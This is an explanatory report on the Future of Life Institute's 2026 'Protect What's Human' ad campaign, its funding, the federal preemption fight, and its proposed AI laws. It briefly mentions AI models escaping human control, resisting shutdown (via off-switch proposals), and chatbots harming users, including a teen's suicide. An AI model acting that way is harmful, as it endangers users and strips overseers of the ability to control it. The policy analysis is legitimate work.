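# The Future of Life Institute's $8 million "Protect What's Human" advertising campaign for AI regulation

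## What is the Future of Life Institute, and what was at stake in AI regulation in early 2026?

On 9 February 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched "Protect What's Human", an advertising campaign of up to $8 million asking Americans to support regulation of artificial intelligence. It began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina with issue advertising, which argues for a policy without asking anyone to vote for or against a candidate.

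In FLI's launch announcement, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, Hardin (2026) promised to take the debate about AI "out of Washington and Silicon Valley". For much of its history, FLI had instead gathered scientists at conferences, paid for research and briefed officials. It changed its approach partly because its appeals to AI companies and politicians had repeatedly failed. The campaign's timing owed much to a fight in Washington over whether states may regulate AI at all.

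### Founders, mission and money

Five people founded FLI in 2014: Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, later a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. The same five still make up the board. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page lists Aguirre as president and chief executive and Tegmark as founder and chair. The institute's newsletter from just before the campaign, *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* (2026), still listed Tegmark as president and Aguirre as executive director.

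The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says on its *About us* page that its mission is to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks and toward benefiting life. It covers biotechnology and nuclear weapons as well as AI, but AI now dominates its work. Its central fear is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially all mental tasks, which FLI believes its developers could not control. Volunteers ran the organization in its early days, but by the time the campaign launched it had more than 35 full-time staff. They included a liaison to religious groups, an organizer for outreach to labor unions and a chief of state affairs, roles that would be of little use to an organization that only funded research.

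FLI's first large donation came from Elon Musk. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) announced that he had given $10 million for a worldwide research program on keeping AI beneficial. That summer FLI picked 37 research teams to share about $7 million, with the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organization, as a second funder (Future of Life Institute, 2015). Musk has since become an AI developer, and FLI now lists his company among those whose money it refuses.

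The second fortune, which was far bigger, came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made FLI an unconditional gift in cryptocurrency. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page calls Buterin "our largest donor by far" but doesn't give the gift's value. The tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show that it was at most $670.5 million, the total contributions FLI reported from all donors that year. FLI had reported less than half a million dollars the year before and no more than $3.3 million in any earlier year, so nearly all of the 2021 total must have come from Buterin. FLI could not spend the full amount, because it reported a loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets in 2021 and another $90 million the next year.

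It is less clear where the money is now. FLI's net assets fell from $537 million at the end of 2021 to $11.6 million a year later, after expenses of $379 million. At the end of 2024 its total assets were $6.3 million, less than the advertising campaign's maximum budget. Yet FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025 and says it covered the gap between income and spending from "funds functioning as an endowment". Most likely, a related organization holds the endowment and transfers money to FLI as needed. That would explain why FLI's 2024 tax return lists $21.1 million in contributions, while an earlier edition of its *Finances* page put that year's income from individual and new donors at only $85,000. The returns also show that a related organization has paid Tegmark since 2023.

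FLI takes no money from AI companies or governments, and it says that Buterin has no part in its decisions, so it can risk offending almost anyone. But it is awkward for a campaign on behalf of "everyday Americans" to draw on an endowment that one cryptocurrency holder created. The $8 million campaign was also a big increase in spending for FLI, which spent $5.8 million on all media and outreach in 2025 and roughly $1.9 million in 2024.

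FLI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so it may use the money for only a limited amount of lobbying and may not use it to take part in elections.

### From research grants to public pressure

In its first years, FLI tried mostly to influence experts. In early 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, industry leaders, economists and lawyers, and in 2017 it held another at Asilomar, California, which produced a set of principles for AI development. The theory was roughly that people building AI would build it carefully if they took the dangers seriously. FLI also made some attempts to reach the public, most successfully with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film about autonomous weapons. FLI's *Our history* page lists more than 100 million views for that film alone, but its *Communications* page lists "75+ million" for the film and its sequel together.

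In March 2023, a couple of weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public language model, FLI published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training of anything more powerful for six months. Training is the long and costly computation in which a model learns from data. FLI wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not stop. The signatories included Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field.

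No major company paused. Musk, the letter's most prominent signatory, was quietly founding an AI company at the time to compete with the ones the letter asked to stop (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). Researchers who worry about AI for other reasons also criticized the letter. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of a paper that FLI had cited in it, objected that it overlooked harms already happening to people with less power than the signatories. But the letter did start an argument about AI risk well outside the field, and that October Tegmark spoke at the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of closed meetings on how to regulate the technology.

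FLI's next big appeal was a full-page advertisement urging California Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models that the state legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to assess whether their systems could cause catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, to take precautions before release, and to keep the ability to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued those who did not. In the advertisement, FLI complimented California's "groundbreaking AI" and asked Newsom to "Protect the public. Protect innovation. Sign SB1047 today." Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that it singled out models for their size and cost whether or not anyone used them for something dangerous. A year later he signed a lighter law covering the same companies.

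The advertisement was a clear precursor to the 2026 campaign, since FLI was already buying space to promote a particular safety law. But it was effectively aimed at one person, who had reasons to listen to others, including the AI companies based in the state.

By October 2025 FLI was asking for much more. In a 30-word statement released on 22 October, the signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, denied that this was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. That reading is generous, because the signatories wanted the work to stop until both conditions were met, and nobody in 2025 could say when, or whether, that would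 happen.

The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists behind modern AI, as well as Prince Harry, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. O'Brien interpreted the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to reach President Donald Trump's supporters while Trump's staff were working to loosen limits on AI. Tegmark had written to the heads of all the major American AI developers, though he didn't expect any of them to sign. He told O'Brien that they were stuck in a race none of them could leave on their own. His aim was to stigmatize that race "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in."

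The US government did not step in. No ban on superintelligence was in force anywhere when the advertisements began.

An exchange in January 2026 helps explain why FLI had largely given up on persuading companies directly. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejected slowing down, arguing that competitors were racing ahead and that nobody could enforce an agreement. In response, Aguirre proposed an assurance contract, in which each party promises to act only if enough of the others make the same promise. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of stopping first and alone, but it does less to solve the enforcement problem, because somebody would still have to catch companies that broke their promise. Governments are the natural candidates for that job, and elected governments respond, at least sometimes, to voters.

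### The fight over state laws

In early 2026 the United States had no general law on AI. Congress had held hearings and passed narrow measures, and states had regulated some uses of AI themselves. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. In 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy. Other states addressed deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) and companion chatbots (designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant).

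The White House and much of the AI industry wanted to end this through preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. Their first serious attempt came in the summer of 2025. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into that year's budget bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority. Senators then rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to refrain from regulating AI to receive certain federal broadband funds.

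Opposition came from both parties. Venzke (2025) wrote to senators on 30 June on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), arguing that the moratorium would undermine existing protections against AI discrimination in housing, credit, education and employment, and would stop states from dealing with newer problems such as chatbots and data centers. Venzke also argued that the broadband condition would make states choose between regulating AI and connecting communities that had poor internet service or none. The letter cited seventeen Republican governors, unusual allies for the ACLU, who had told the Senate that they could not support taking away "states' powers to protect our citizens". They included Iowa's governor, the only Republican governor in the five states where FLI would begin its campaign.

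On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The only vote to keep it came from Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, another of FLI's five states.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, hoping to attach it to the annual defense bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling, so the order worked indirectly. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened the states on that list with the loss of some broadband money. It also directed White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state ones, while leaving some areas, including child safety, to the states.

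The case for preemption is better than its opponents tend to admit. Companies serve the same AI model to the whole country over the internet and cannot easily run a separate version for each state. They therefore have to satisfy every state at once, and the strictest legislature ends up writing the rules for people who never elected it. A ten-person startup also cannot pay lawyers to track fifty sets of rules, as Google can, so a patchwork of state laws may protect the very companies it is supposed to restrain. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse FLI of a "doomerism" that would slow innovation and hand China ground in the AI race. If the country that leads in AI gains a lasting military and economic advantage, even modest delays could have serious consequences.

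The main argument on the other side is that if Washington blocks state laws first and Congress then fails to act, there will be no rules at all. This is plausible, since Congress has argued about a general privacy law for years without passing one. Blocking the states would also make a federal law less likely. Companies that face a growing number of state laws have a strong reason to ask Congress for a single national standard and to accept some real obligations in exchange, and blocking those laws would remove much of that reason. Venzke added that states' efforts to refine their approaches would give Congress a foundation to build on.

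The strength of the patchwork argument depends on what would replace the state laws. It is a good argument for a national standard, which many people who want strict regulation would welcome, but a much weaker one for the 2025 moratorium, which offered no standard at all. The December order partly addressed this objection by calling for a draft law, but the lawsuits and the funding threat could go ahead before Congress passed it. The argument about China is also stronger against some state laws than others. A law that made developers wait for official approval before training a new model might well slow the leading companies, but it is hard to see how Colorado's rules on hiring software would.

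FLI launched its campaign 60 days after Trump signed the order. The Commerce Department's list was due in March. FLI was making what Hardin called an initial "six to seven figure investment" in each of the five states, several of which were considering new AI laws.

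## What did the campaign put on air, where, and for how much?

Protect What's Human opened with two 60-second advertisements, "Hands" and "Wisdom". They began running on television, streaming services and other online platforms on 9 February 2026, the day FLI announced the campaign. FLI has not published its total spending on them.

### The two advertisements

Cardinal & Pine, a North Carolina news site, described the images in both ads together. They show farmers running their hands over wheat, carpenters cutting wood, parents talking to their children, and children riding bikes, reading and playing guitar. The farmers and carpenters are presumably in "Hands", and most of the children in "Wisdom".

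"Hands" is the more patriotic of the two. The narrator says that "our hands built America" and that hands carve, shape, teach and care. The narrator adds that Americans have always had tools that made them faster and more capable, but those tools never replaced the people who held them, because a machine can't take pride in a day's work "or teach a son right from wrong". The narrator concludes that the most important intelligence is human and that the hands that built the country must build whatever comes next. The ad ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI" on the screen.

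The part about tools is historically shaky. Around 1900, roughly two in five American workers worked on farms. Today fewer than one in fifty do, largely because machines let each farmer produce far more. Tools replaced many of the people who used them, even if most of those workers' children and grandchildren found other work.

The line also supports FLI's case less than it seems to, because a viewer who accepts that tools have never replaced anyone could reasonably conclude that AI won't either. To favor regulation, the viewer has to believe that AI is a different kind of thing from a plow or a power saw, and the narration FLI published doesn't include a reason to believe this. Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, did give one before the launch, when he told Cardinal & Pine that companies are deliberately building AI as "a human replacement", for workers but also "as companions, as therapists,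 as lovers, everything".

"Wisdom" consists largely of questions. Combs, in *'Protect what's human'*, quoted the narrator asking whether young Americans will still have the friendships, teachers, coaches and "first dates that shaped us", whether they will care about being creative when an app can imagine anything for them, and whether they will think for themselves. The narrator then says that no machine can bring up a child, which hardly anyone will dispute, and that "we should have a say" in where AI goes. Asking questions means FLI doesn't have to show that chatbots are already crowding out friends and teachers, because viewers who worry about it will supply the answer themselves.

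Both ads are milder in tone than Aguirre, who commissioned them. He told Cardinal & Pine that the threat from AI "is coming in like a freight train" and that people have "a matter of a year or two" to get it under control, but the published narration gives no deadline.

It is also unclear what viewers are supposed to do. Almost no television viewer can carry out the instruction "Regulate AI", and the parts of the ads that FLI and reporters quoted don't name a bill, a company or a politician. Aguirre called the ads a call to action and said that the public has "to demand change from the government". He had a specific change in mind, safety testing by outsiders before companies release AI systems, but the quoted narration doesn't mention it.

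FLI makes more concrete requests online. The campaign has its own website and social media channels, as well as a page on FLI's main site, *Protect what's human*, where visitors can sign up for "action alerts", download material to post on social media, and find advice on raising the subject with family and friends. The alerts invite people to act "at the moment when it matters most", so the ads were probably meant to find sympathetic people whom FLI could later ask to contact a lawmaker about a particular vote. This is sensible, since an ad finished before February could not address changes a committee made to a bill in March. But it only works if television viewers go on to sign up, and FLI has not published how many did.

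On the same page, the sponsor demands much more than either ad does, and more than the word "regulate" suggests: "We must stop the development of superhuman AI." It isn't clear whether the ads directed viewers to that page or only to the campaign's own website.

### Why these five states?

In the announcement, Hardin said the campaign was starting outside Washington and Silicon Valley because regulating AI had "massive bipartisan support" there, but the views of ordinary Americans were missing from the 2026 election conversation while political committees opposed to regulation poured money into it. The campaign was meant to tell those people's stories and show that policymakers were at odds with their constituents. "Hands" and "Wisdom" seem to do little to show that disagreement, since the quoted narration doesn't mention policymakers.

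This explains why FLI left Washington, but FLI has not publicly explained why it chose Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The closest thing to a reason in its announcement is the remark that "several" of the five were considering new AI laws. That doesn't distinguish them much from other states, because legislators in nearly every state were introducing AI bills at the time, and "several" suggests that the description did not fit all five.

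Anything beyond this is inference, but the electoral calendar may help explain the choice of states. All five had a US Senate election in November 2026. That alone is weak evidence, because about 35 states had one, and five states picked at random would all have one roughly 15% of the time. The kind of race is stronger evidence. In Iowa, Kentucky, Michigan and North Carolina the sitting senator was retiring, and fewer than a dozen states had an open seat. In Maine, Democrats considered the Republican incumbent, Susan Collins, one of their best targets. If FLI wanted AI to come up in races where candidates were still working out their positions, these states suited that aim well. As a charity it could not support any of those candidates, but it could talk about AI regulation in places where they were listening closely to voters.

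FLI may also have chosen the five states to look nonpartisan. Donald Trump carried all of them except Maine in 2024, while Democrats held the governor's office in four. Another possible reason is that airtime in Iowa, Kentucky and Maine costs much less than in New York or Los Angeles. These explanations are compatible, and FLI may have considered all of them or none.

The five states have about 30 million residents, or roughly one American in eleven. FLI called the campaign "nationwide" in the title of its announcement, and its Communications page describes "a national ad campaign airing in the US". That description is generous for the television advertising but fits the social media channels better, since people anywhere could watch and share the ads there. FLI's 1 March newsletter, *DoW vs. Anthropic*, encouraged subscribers to do so.

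### How much money?

FLI originally said the campaign "could spend up to $8 million", which set a maximum without committing it to spend close to that amount. Reporters mostly dropped the qualification. By the next day, Combs was writing about an "$8 million advertising blitz", and Cardinal & Pine also called it an $8 million campaign. The headline on Combs's article described the blitz as "against AI", although Aguirre had insisted in the announcement that the campaign "isn't anti-tech".

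FLI's own language became slightly firmer. On 4 March, Hardin (2026) wrote in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that the campaign "will spend up to $8 million", which still sets no minimum. The newsletter three days earlier called the campaign "multimillion dollar" without giving a figure.

Only one state's share is public. Cardinal & Pine reported that FLI was spending $1.2 million on television, streaming and online ads in North Carolina. That leaves at most $6.8 million for the other four states and any that FLI might add later. That remainder may also have to cover making the ads and running the website, because FLI described the $8 million as money to "engage" Americans, which is broader than buying airtime.

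The total could be as low as $1.6 million. FLI promised an initial six to seven figures in each state, which could mean as little as $100,000 in each of four states, on top of North Carolina's $1.2 million. FLI's statements and press reports are therefore consistent with any total from $1.6 million to $8 million.

The states' populations offer a rough guide to where in that range the first round of spending fell. North Carolina has about 11 million people, so $1.2 million is around 11 cents per resident. At that rate, all five states would have cost about $3.3 million. To spend the full $8 million, FLI would have had to average $1.7 million in each of the other four states. That is more than it spent in North Carolina, which is the largest of the five and has more than twice as many people as Iowa, Kentucky or Maine. The initial purchases therefore probably came to well under $8 million,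 unless the $1.2 million was only a first installment or production was very expensive. This estimate is rough because advertising prices vary a lot between markets and FLI may have had reasons to concentrate on a small state.

Some of the missing figures are probably in public records. Federal law requires television stations to keep public files on ads about national legislative issues, including what the sponsor paid, and an ad calling for AI regulation should qualify while Congress is debating the subject. Nobody seems to have published a total across stations. Streaming services have no equivalent duty. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, discloses spending ranges for ads it classifies as being about social issues. Google's American political advertising reports mainly cover ads that feature candidates, officeholders, parties or ballot measures, and "Hands" and "Wisdom" do not appear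 to feature any of these.

FLI's 2026 tax return, which it will file in 2027, should show its total advertising spending for the year. The return may not separate this campaign from FLI's other promotion, and it won't break the spending down by state.

### What happened after the launch?

The ads were live in all five states on 4 March, according to Hardin's second announcement. Cardinal & Pine reported that month that "Hands" was running in North Carolina and a few other states. There is no clear public evidence of how long the ads stayed on the air after March.

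FLI's next newsletter, *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?*, contained no news of the ads. It led with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of 33 principles whose backers included labor unions, faith groups and conservative media figures. In FLI's newsletter archive, which runs to 5 November, only the 1 March edition's summary mentions Protect What's Human. The summaries are only about a line long, so a small development could easily be left out, but a new round of ads in new states would have been an obvious thing to include. FLI does not appear to have announced one by early December.

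The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has not announced that the campaign is over. In October, eight months after the first advertisements aired, FLI still described Protect What's Human on its Communications page as a movement "kicking off" with advertisements. At the start of December it still listed the campaign among its recent projects on its home page. FLI may have stopped buying television time in the spring and kept the name for its website and social media, or it may have continued advertising without publicizing it. By October it had also held the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day meeting of more than 650 leaders and advocates in Washington.

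## What rules does the Institute want governments to adopt?

In the ads, FLI asks viewers to support regulation but doesn't name a bill. It has stated its demands elsewhere. Aguirre gave reporters a minimum demand before the launch, and FLI released a declaration of 33 principles in March 2026 and three model bills for state legislatures in July. Some of these demands resemble existing state laws, but others, including Aguirre's minimum, appear to go further than any US legislature has gone.

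### Should governments treat AI like a drug?

Aguirre wants outsiders to test AI systems before companies release them. He told Cardinal & Pine that a company could give a new system to several hundred million people tomorrow and "nobody knows whether it increases suicidal ideation". Companies may test for this privately, but nobody outside can stop a release. He would model the rules on how governments regulate medicines.

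FLI has wanted something similar since at least 2023. *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023) proposed licensing the most powerful systems and making developers prove that each was fit for release. FLI wrote it after prominent researchers signed a one-sentence warning about human extinction. That October, FLI and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, called for federal licensing in an open letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*.

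In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, without testing whether it was safe, and more than 100 people died. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts that Congress responded the next year by empowering the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review drugs before companies could market them. Since 1962 companies have also had to show that their drugs work. They test drugs in laboratories and on animals, then run trials on people, usually in three phases that grow from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA examines the results and decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use. After approval it collects reports of side effects.

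Chatbots, like drugs, reach large numbers of people. If a chatbot made one in 100,000 of its 500 million users suicidal, that would be 5,000 people, but no family or doctor would see enough cases to notice the pattern. The company might notice, but it would have commercial reasons not to disclose it. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the technology industry, pointed out that drug developers must give the FDA large numbers of internal documents, which the agency then reformats for the public.

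Antidepressants show that trials can reveal a lot, but slowly. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 trials in children and adolescents and found suicidal thoughts or behavior in about 4% of those taking the drugs, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. The FDA could discover this only because companies had run placebo-controlled trials. But each trial was too small to settle the question, and doctors had been prescribing some of the drugs for years. A trial needs more than 1,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of that size. Researchers could run a trial that large on a chatbot by giving it to half of a group of volunteers, but the company might well replace the model before the results came in.

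The comparison is weaker in other ways too. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, so it can weigh a specific benefit against specific risks, but a chatbot may help one person write software and another get through a divorce. A pill also stays the same after approval, while companies keep changing their chatbots.

AI has no agreed safety standard either, although testers can measure some parts of safety. The Washington Examiner's *False GUARD*, an opinion article against banning children from chatbots, cited a child-safety benchmark on which OpenAI's score rose from 37% for a model released in May 2024 to 71% for one released in March 2026. The article used these figures to argue that companies may make chatbots safe faster than regulators could. The figures also suggest that an outside evaluator could measure child safety, and that a leading product still had plenty of room to improve.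 Catastrophic risks are much harder to test for, because nobody can run a trial in which some of the models escape human control.

### Cost, delay and China

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that an AI regulator could delay tools that read medical scans or find security flaws. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, while AI models often last 10 to 15 months. The article also argues that regulators have reason to be too cautious, because nobody blames them for the "invisible graveyard" of people who die waiting for effective treatments.

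The 10-to-15-year figure is misleading here because most of that time goes to laboratory research and trials. The FDA usually takes about a year or less to review a finished application. AI reviews could be even quicker. According to Marcus in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that developers share models with a standards body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. But a regulator can be too cautious even when its reviews are short, and the cost of preparing for one would burden a startup more than Google.

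Aguirre replies that guardrails protect human values and don't strangle innovation, and that AI companies "imagine that they are exempt" from measures that apply to everyone else. He also told Cardinal & Pine that the fixes are relatively simple because if the law requires AI systems to be accurate and safe, developers will make them so. This is too optimistic, since developers already have strong commercial reasons to stop chatbots from making things up and haven't fully managed it. Strict drug laws don't make most experimental drugs work, either, and roughly nine in ten that enter human trials never reach the market. A serious testing law would sometimes keep AI products off the market too, and FLI would do better to defend that effect than to imply it is small.

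On China, FLI argues that winning the AI race would bring no benefit. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argued against building either superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. His chapter *How to not build AGI* calls AGI "power-absorbing rather than power-granting". If its makers would lose control of it, neither country gains by building it first. This is a good reply for people who already think such systems would be uncontrollable, but most supporters of the race do not. The argument has little bearing on ordinary chatbots, but a month's review of a consumer product would hardly change the military balance.

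In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws across the digital economy. Some Trump administration officials then came to favor testing and pressed for FDA-style vetting, according to *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article from AEI. AEI, a free-market think tank, opposed the idea, arguing that AI models are not drugs.

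### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI sets out its wider program in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which about 90 people met to finalize at a New Orleans hotel on 26–28 January 2026. Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that the guests didn't know who else was coming until they arrived. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and progressive organizers. Tegmark had invited participants personally after a trial meeting in Manhattan.

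FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, called this "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen companies' size and money dominate other meetings. In contrast, Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the principles from FLI's 2017 conference at Asilomar. The drawback of excluding industry is that nobody who would have to comply was there to point out what might be unworkable. At least 94% of attendees approved each of the 33 principles. That is less impressive because FLI chose the guests, but they included allies of Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, two groups that don't often agree.

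The first organizations to sign *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. By early December, 908 people and 313 organizations had signed. One of the people was Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, who had announced a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence" only months before the New Orleans meeting. The PDF version, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), commits signatories only to "the spirit of" the principles, which makes his signature easier to understand. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest US union federation, used the same phrase and attached its own list of demands, including stronger collective bargaining, which the principles don't mention.

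The Declaration has five parts:

- "Keeping Humans in Charge" covers human control of AI, including the power to override it and shut it down.
- "Avoiding Concentration of Power" opposes AI monopolies and bailouts, and calls for sharing the economic gains.
- "Protecting the Human Experience" deals with children, families, addictive design and the labeling of AI-generated content. It also contains the demand that chatbots, "like drugs", undergo testing before release for increased suicidal ideation and other known harms.
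- "Human Agency and Liberty" covers privacy and free speech, and rejects legal personhood for AI.
- "Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies" would make companies, and sometimes their executives, answer for harm.

The superintelligence clause repeats the ban in FLI's October 2025 statement almost word for word, including both conditions for lifting it. The Declaration doesn't say who would judge when scientists had reached a consensus on safety, or how much public support would count as "strong public buy-in". A small group of determined skeptics could perhaps keep the ban in place indefinitely.

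Another clause requires powerful systems to have an off-switch that lets human operators "promptly shut them down". A company can do this fairly easily for a model on its own servers. It can't do it for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the model themselves. Read strictly, the clause would end the release of powerful open-weight models, although the Declaration never mentions them. For highly autonomous systems that might be hard to control, the signatories also want independent review before development starts, which goes well beyond Aguirre's minimum of testing before release.

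The liability clauses would hold developers and deployers responsible for defects and inadequate safety controls. Executives would face criminal penalties if they were responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

### The three model bills

FLI published its model bills on 24 July 2026. Aguirre would prefer federal rules, but states were the more realistic audience while Congress had not passed a general AI law.

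The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026) would turn his minimum into law. It covers any conversational AI available to the general public, so it would apply to ChatGPT as well as to talking toys. Before a chatbot's release, an evaluator would have to certify that it met state standards on mental health, physical harm, data practices, age-appropriate design and financial exploitation. The state would assign the evaluator and pay it from a fund supported by companies' fees, so companies couldn't choose a lenient one. Evaluators would simulate long conversations with minors, try to break the chatbot's safeguards and publish their reports.

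A company would need a new evaluation every year and after any "substantive change", including changes to the model's weights or safety filters. The objection about delay is strongest here because the bill has no exception for urgent repairs. A company that found a dangerous gap in its filters might have to wait for an evaluator before closing it. The deadlines also conflict, since chatbots already in use would have to submit to evaluation within three months, while the state would have 180 days to write its standards.

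The bill would also make companies pay for any "actual injury" their chatbot caused a user of any age, even if they had taken all reasonable care. State attorneys general could seek at least $7,500 for each negligent violation, with each affected minor counted separately. At that rate, one design flaw that affected 100,000 minors could cost a company $750 million, although states could choose a different figure. Injured users could sue as well. FLI's summary lists Megan Garcia as an endorser. Her 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of intense conversations with a companion chatbot. The summary presents the bill as protecting children "without banning AI". The bill wouldn't ban AI in general, but it would ban any public chatbot that failed its evaluation.

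For larger disasters, FLI relies on lawsuits. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would declare the development of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) abnormally dangerous, a legal category that traditionally includes blasting. Developers would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for the harm even if they had been careful, when a model caused at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm, but they wouldn't have to prove negligence, which FLI considers "an impossible burden" when the evidence is inside the company.

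Only developers that used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run would be liable, and the bill exempts independent deployers, universities and users. Anyone who released a frontier model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by other people's modified versions. Victims and the state attorney general could sue.

Liability works poorly for the worst disasters because a company can't pay more than it has. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) illustrates this with COVID-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. Once the damage is enough to bankrupt a company, making it worse costs the company nothing more, so the threat of a lawsuit stops encouraging extra care. The bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance or conduct testing. The computing threshold is another weak point. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned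 that rules based on training computation may quickly go out of date, and a company that built an equally dangerous model more efficiently would escape this one.

The third bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), accompanies FLI's paper on AI personhood. It would class frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, as with cars or power tools. Victims would have to show that a model was defective, and courts would consider whether people could control it, how well the developer had secured it and whether the developer had tested it properly before release. A developer could legally skip the testing, but would then find it harder to defend itself in court. Developers would also have to keep safety records for six years, and a judge could count missing records against them.

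The personhood clause stops a company from arguing that its model acted on its own. FLI's *Should AIs Be People Too* describes an argument that AI systems with legal personhood could take on liability for actions no human intended, which FLI wants to prevent. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* objects that scientists disagree about whether AI could be conscious and that legislation can't settle the question. This is a reasonable objection to a permanent ban on rights for AI, but a state could drop the ban and still hold companies responsible for what their models do.

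The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) makes this bill sound narrower than it is. Its summary says that only frontier developers are liable, not startups, and gives 10^26 operations as the threshold. Under the bill, a company can qualify as a frontier developer without reaching that threshold if it develops a general-purpose model that could cause death or severe psychological harm without meaningful human control. That could include a small chatbot company. Distributors and deployers can also be liable, as the summary later says.

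Both liability bills would apply whenever people in the state could access the model, even if the harm happened elsewhere. One state's law could therefore allow lawsuits over harm anywhere in the country, which is what supporters of a national standard complain about. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan prefers a more gradual approach, in which judges adapt negligence law and borrow a rule from product cases that lets a malfunction itself count as evidence against the maker.

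### How far are the demands from existing law?

The ban on AI personhood would change the least. No state treats AI as a legal person, and Idaho and Utah had already ruled it out by statute. The child-safety bill's rules on disclosure and suicide prevention also have close precedents. California and New York require companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Both states also require reminders at least every three hours that the user isn't talking to a person, though California requires these only for minors. FLI wants hourly reminders for everyone on all public chatbots.

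Product liability is a slightly bigger step. Every state has product liability law, but courts are still working out case by case whether it covers AI. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed Garcia to pursue claims that the app her son used was defective. FLI's bill would settle the question by statute. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill described in UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, would do much the same nationally, but Congress hasn't passed it.

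Mandatory off-switches nearly became law once, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. Strict liability for catastrophes is further from becoming law, since even SB 1047 required developers only to take reasonable care. Industry has fought milder proposals than strict liability. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, called New York's frontier model safety bill "unworkable", according to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*.

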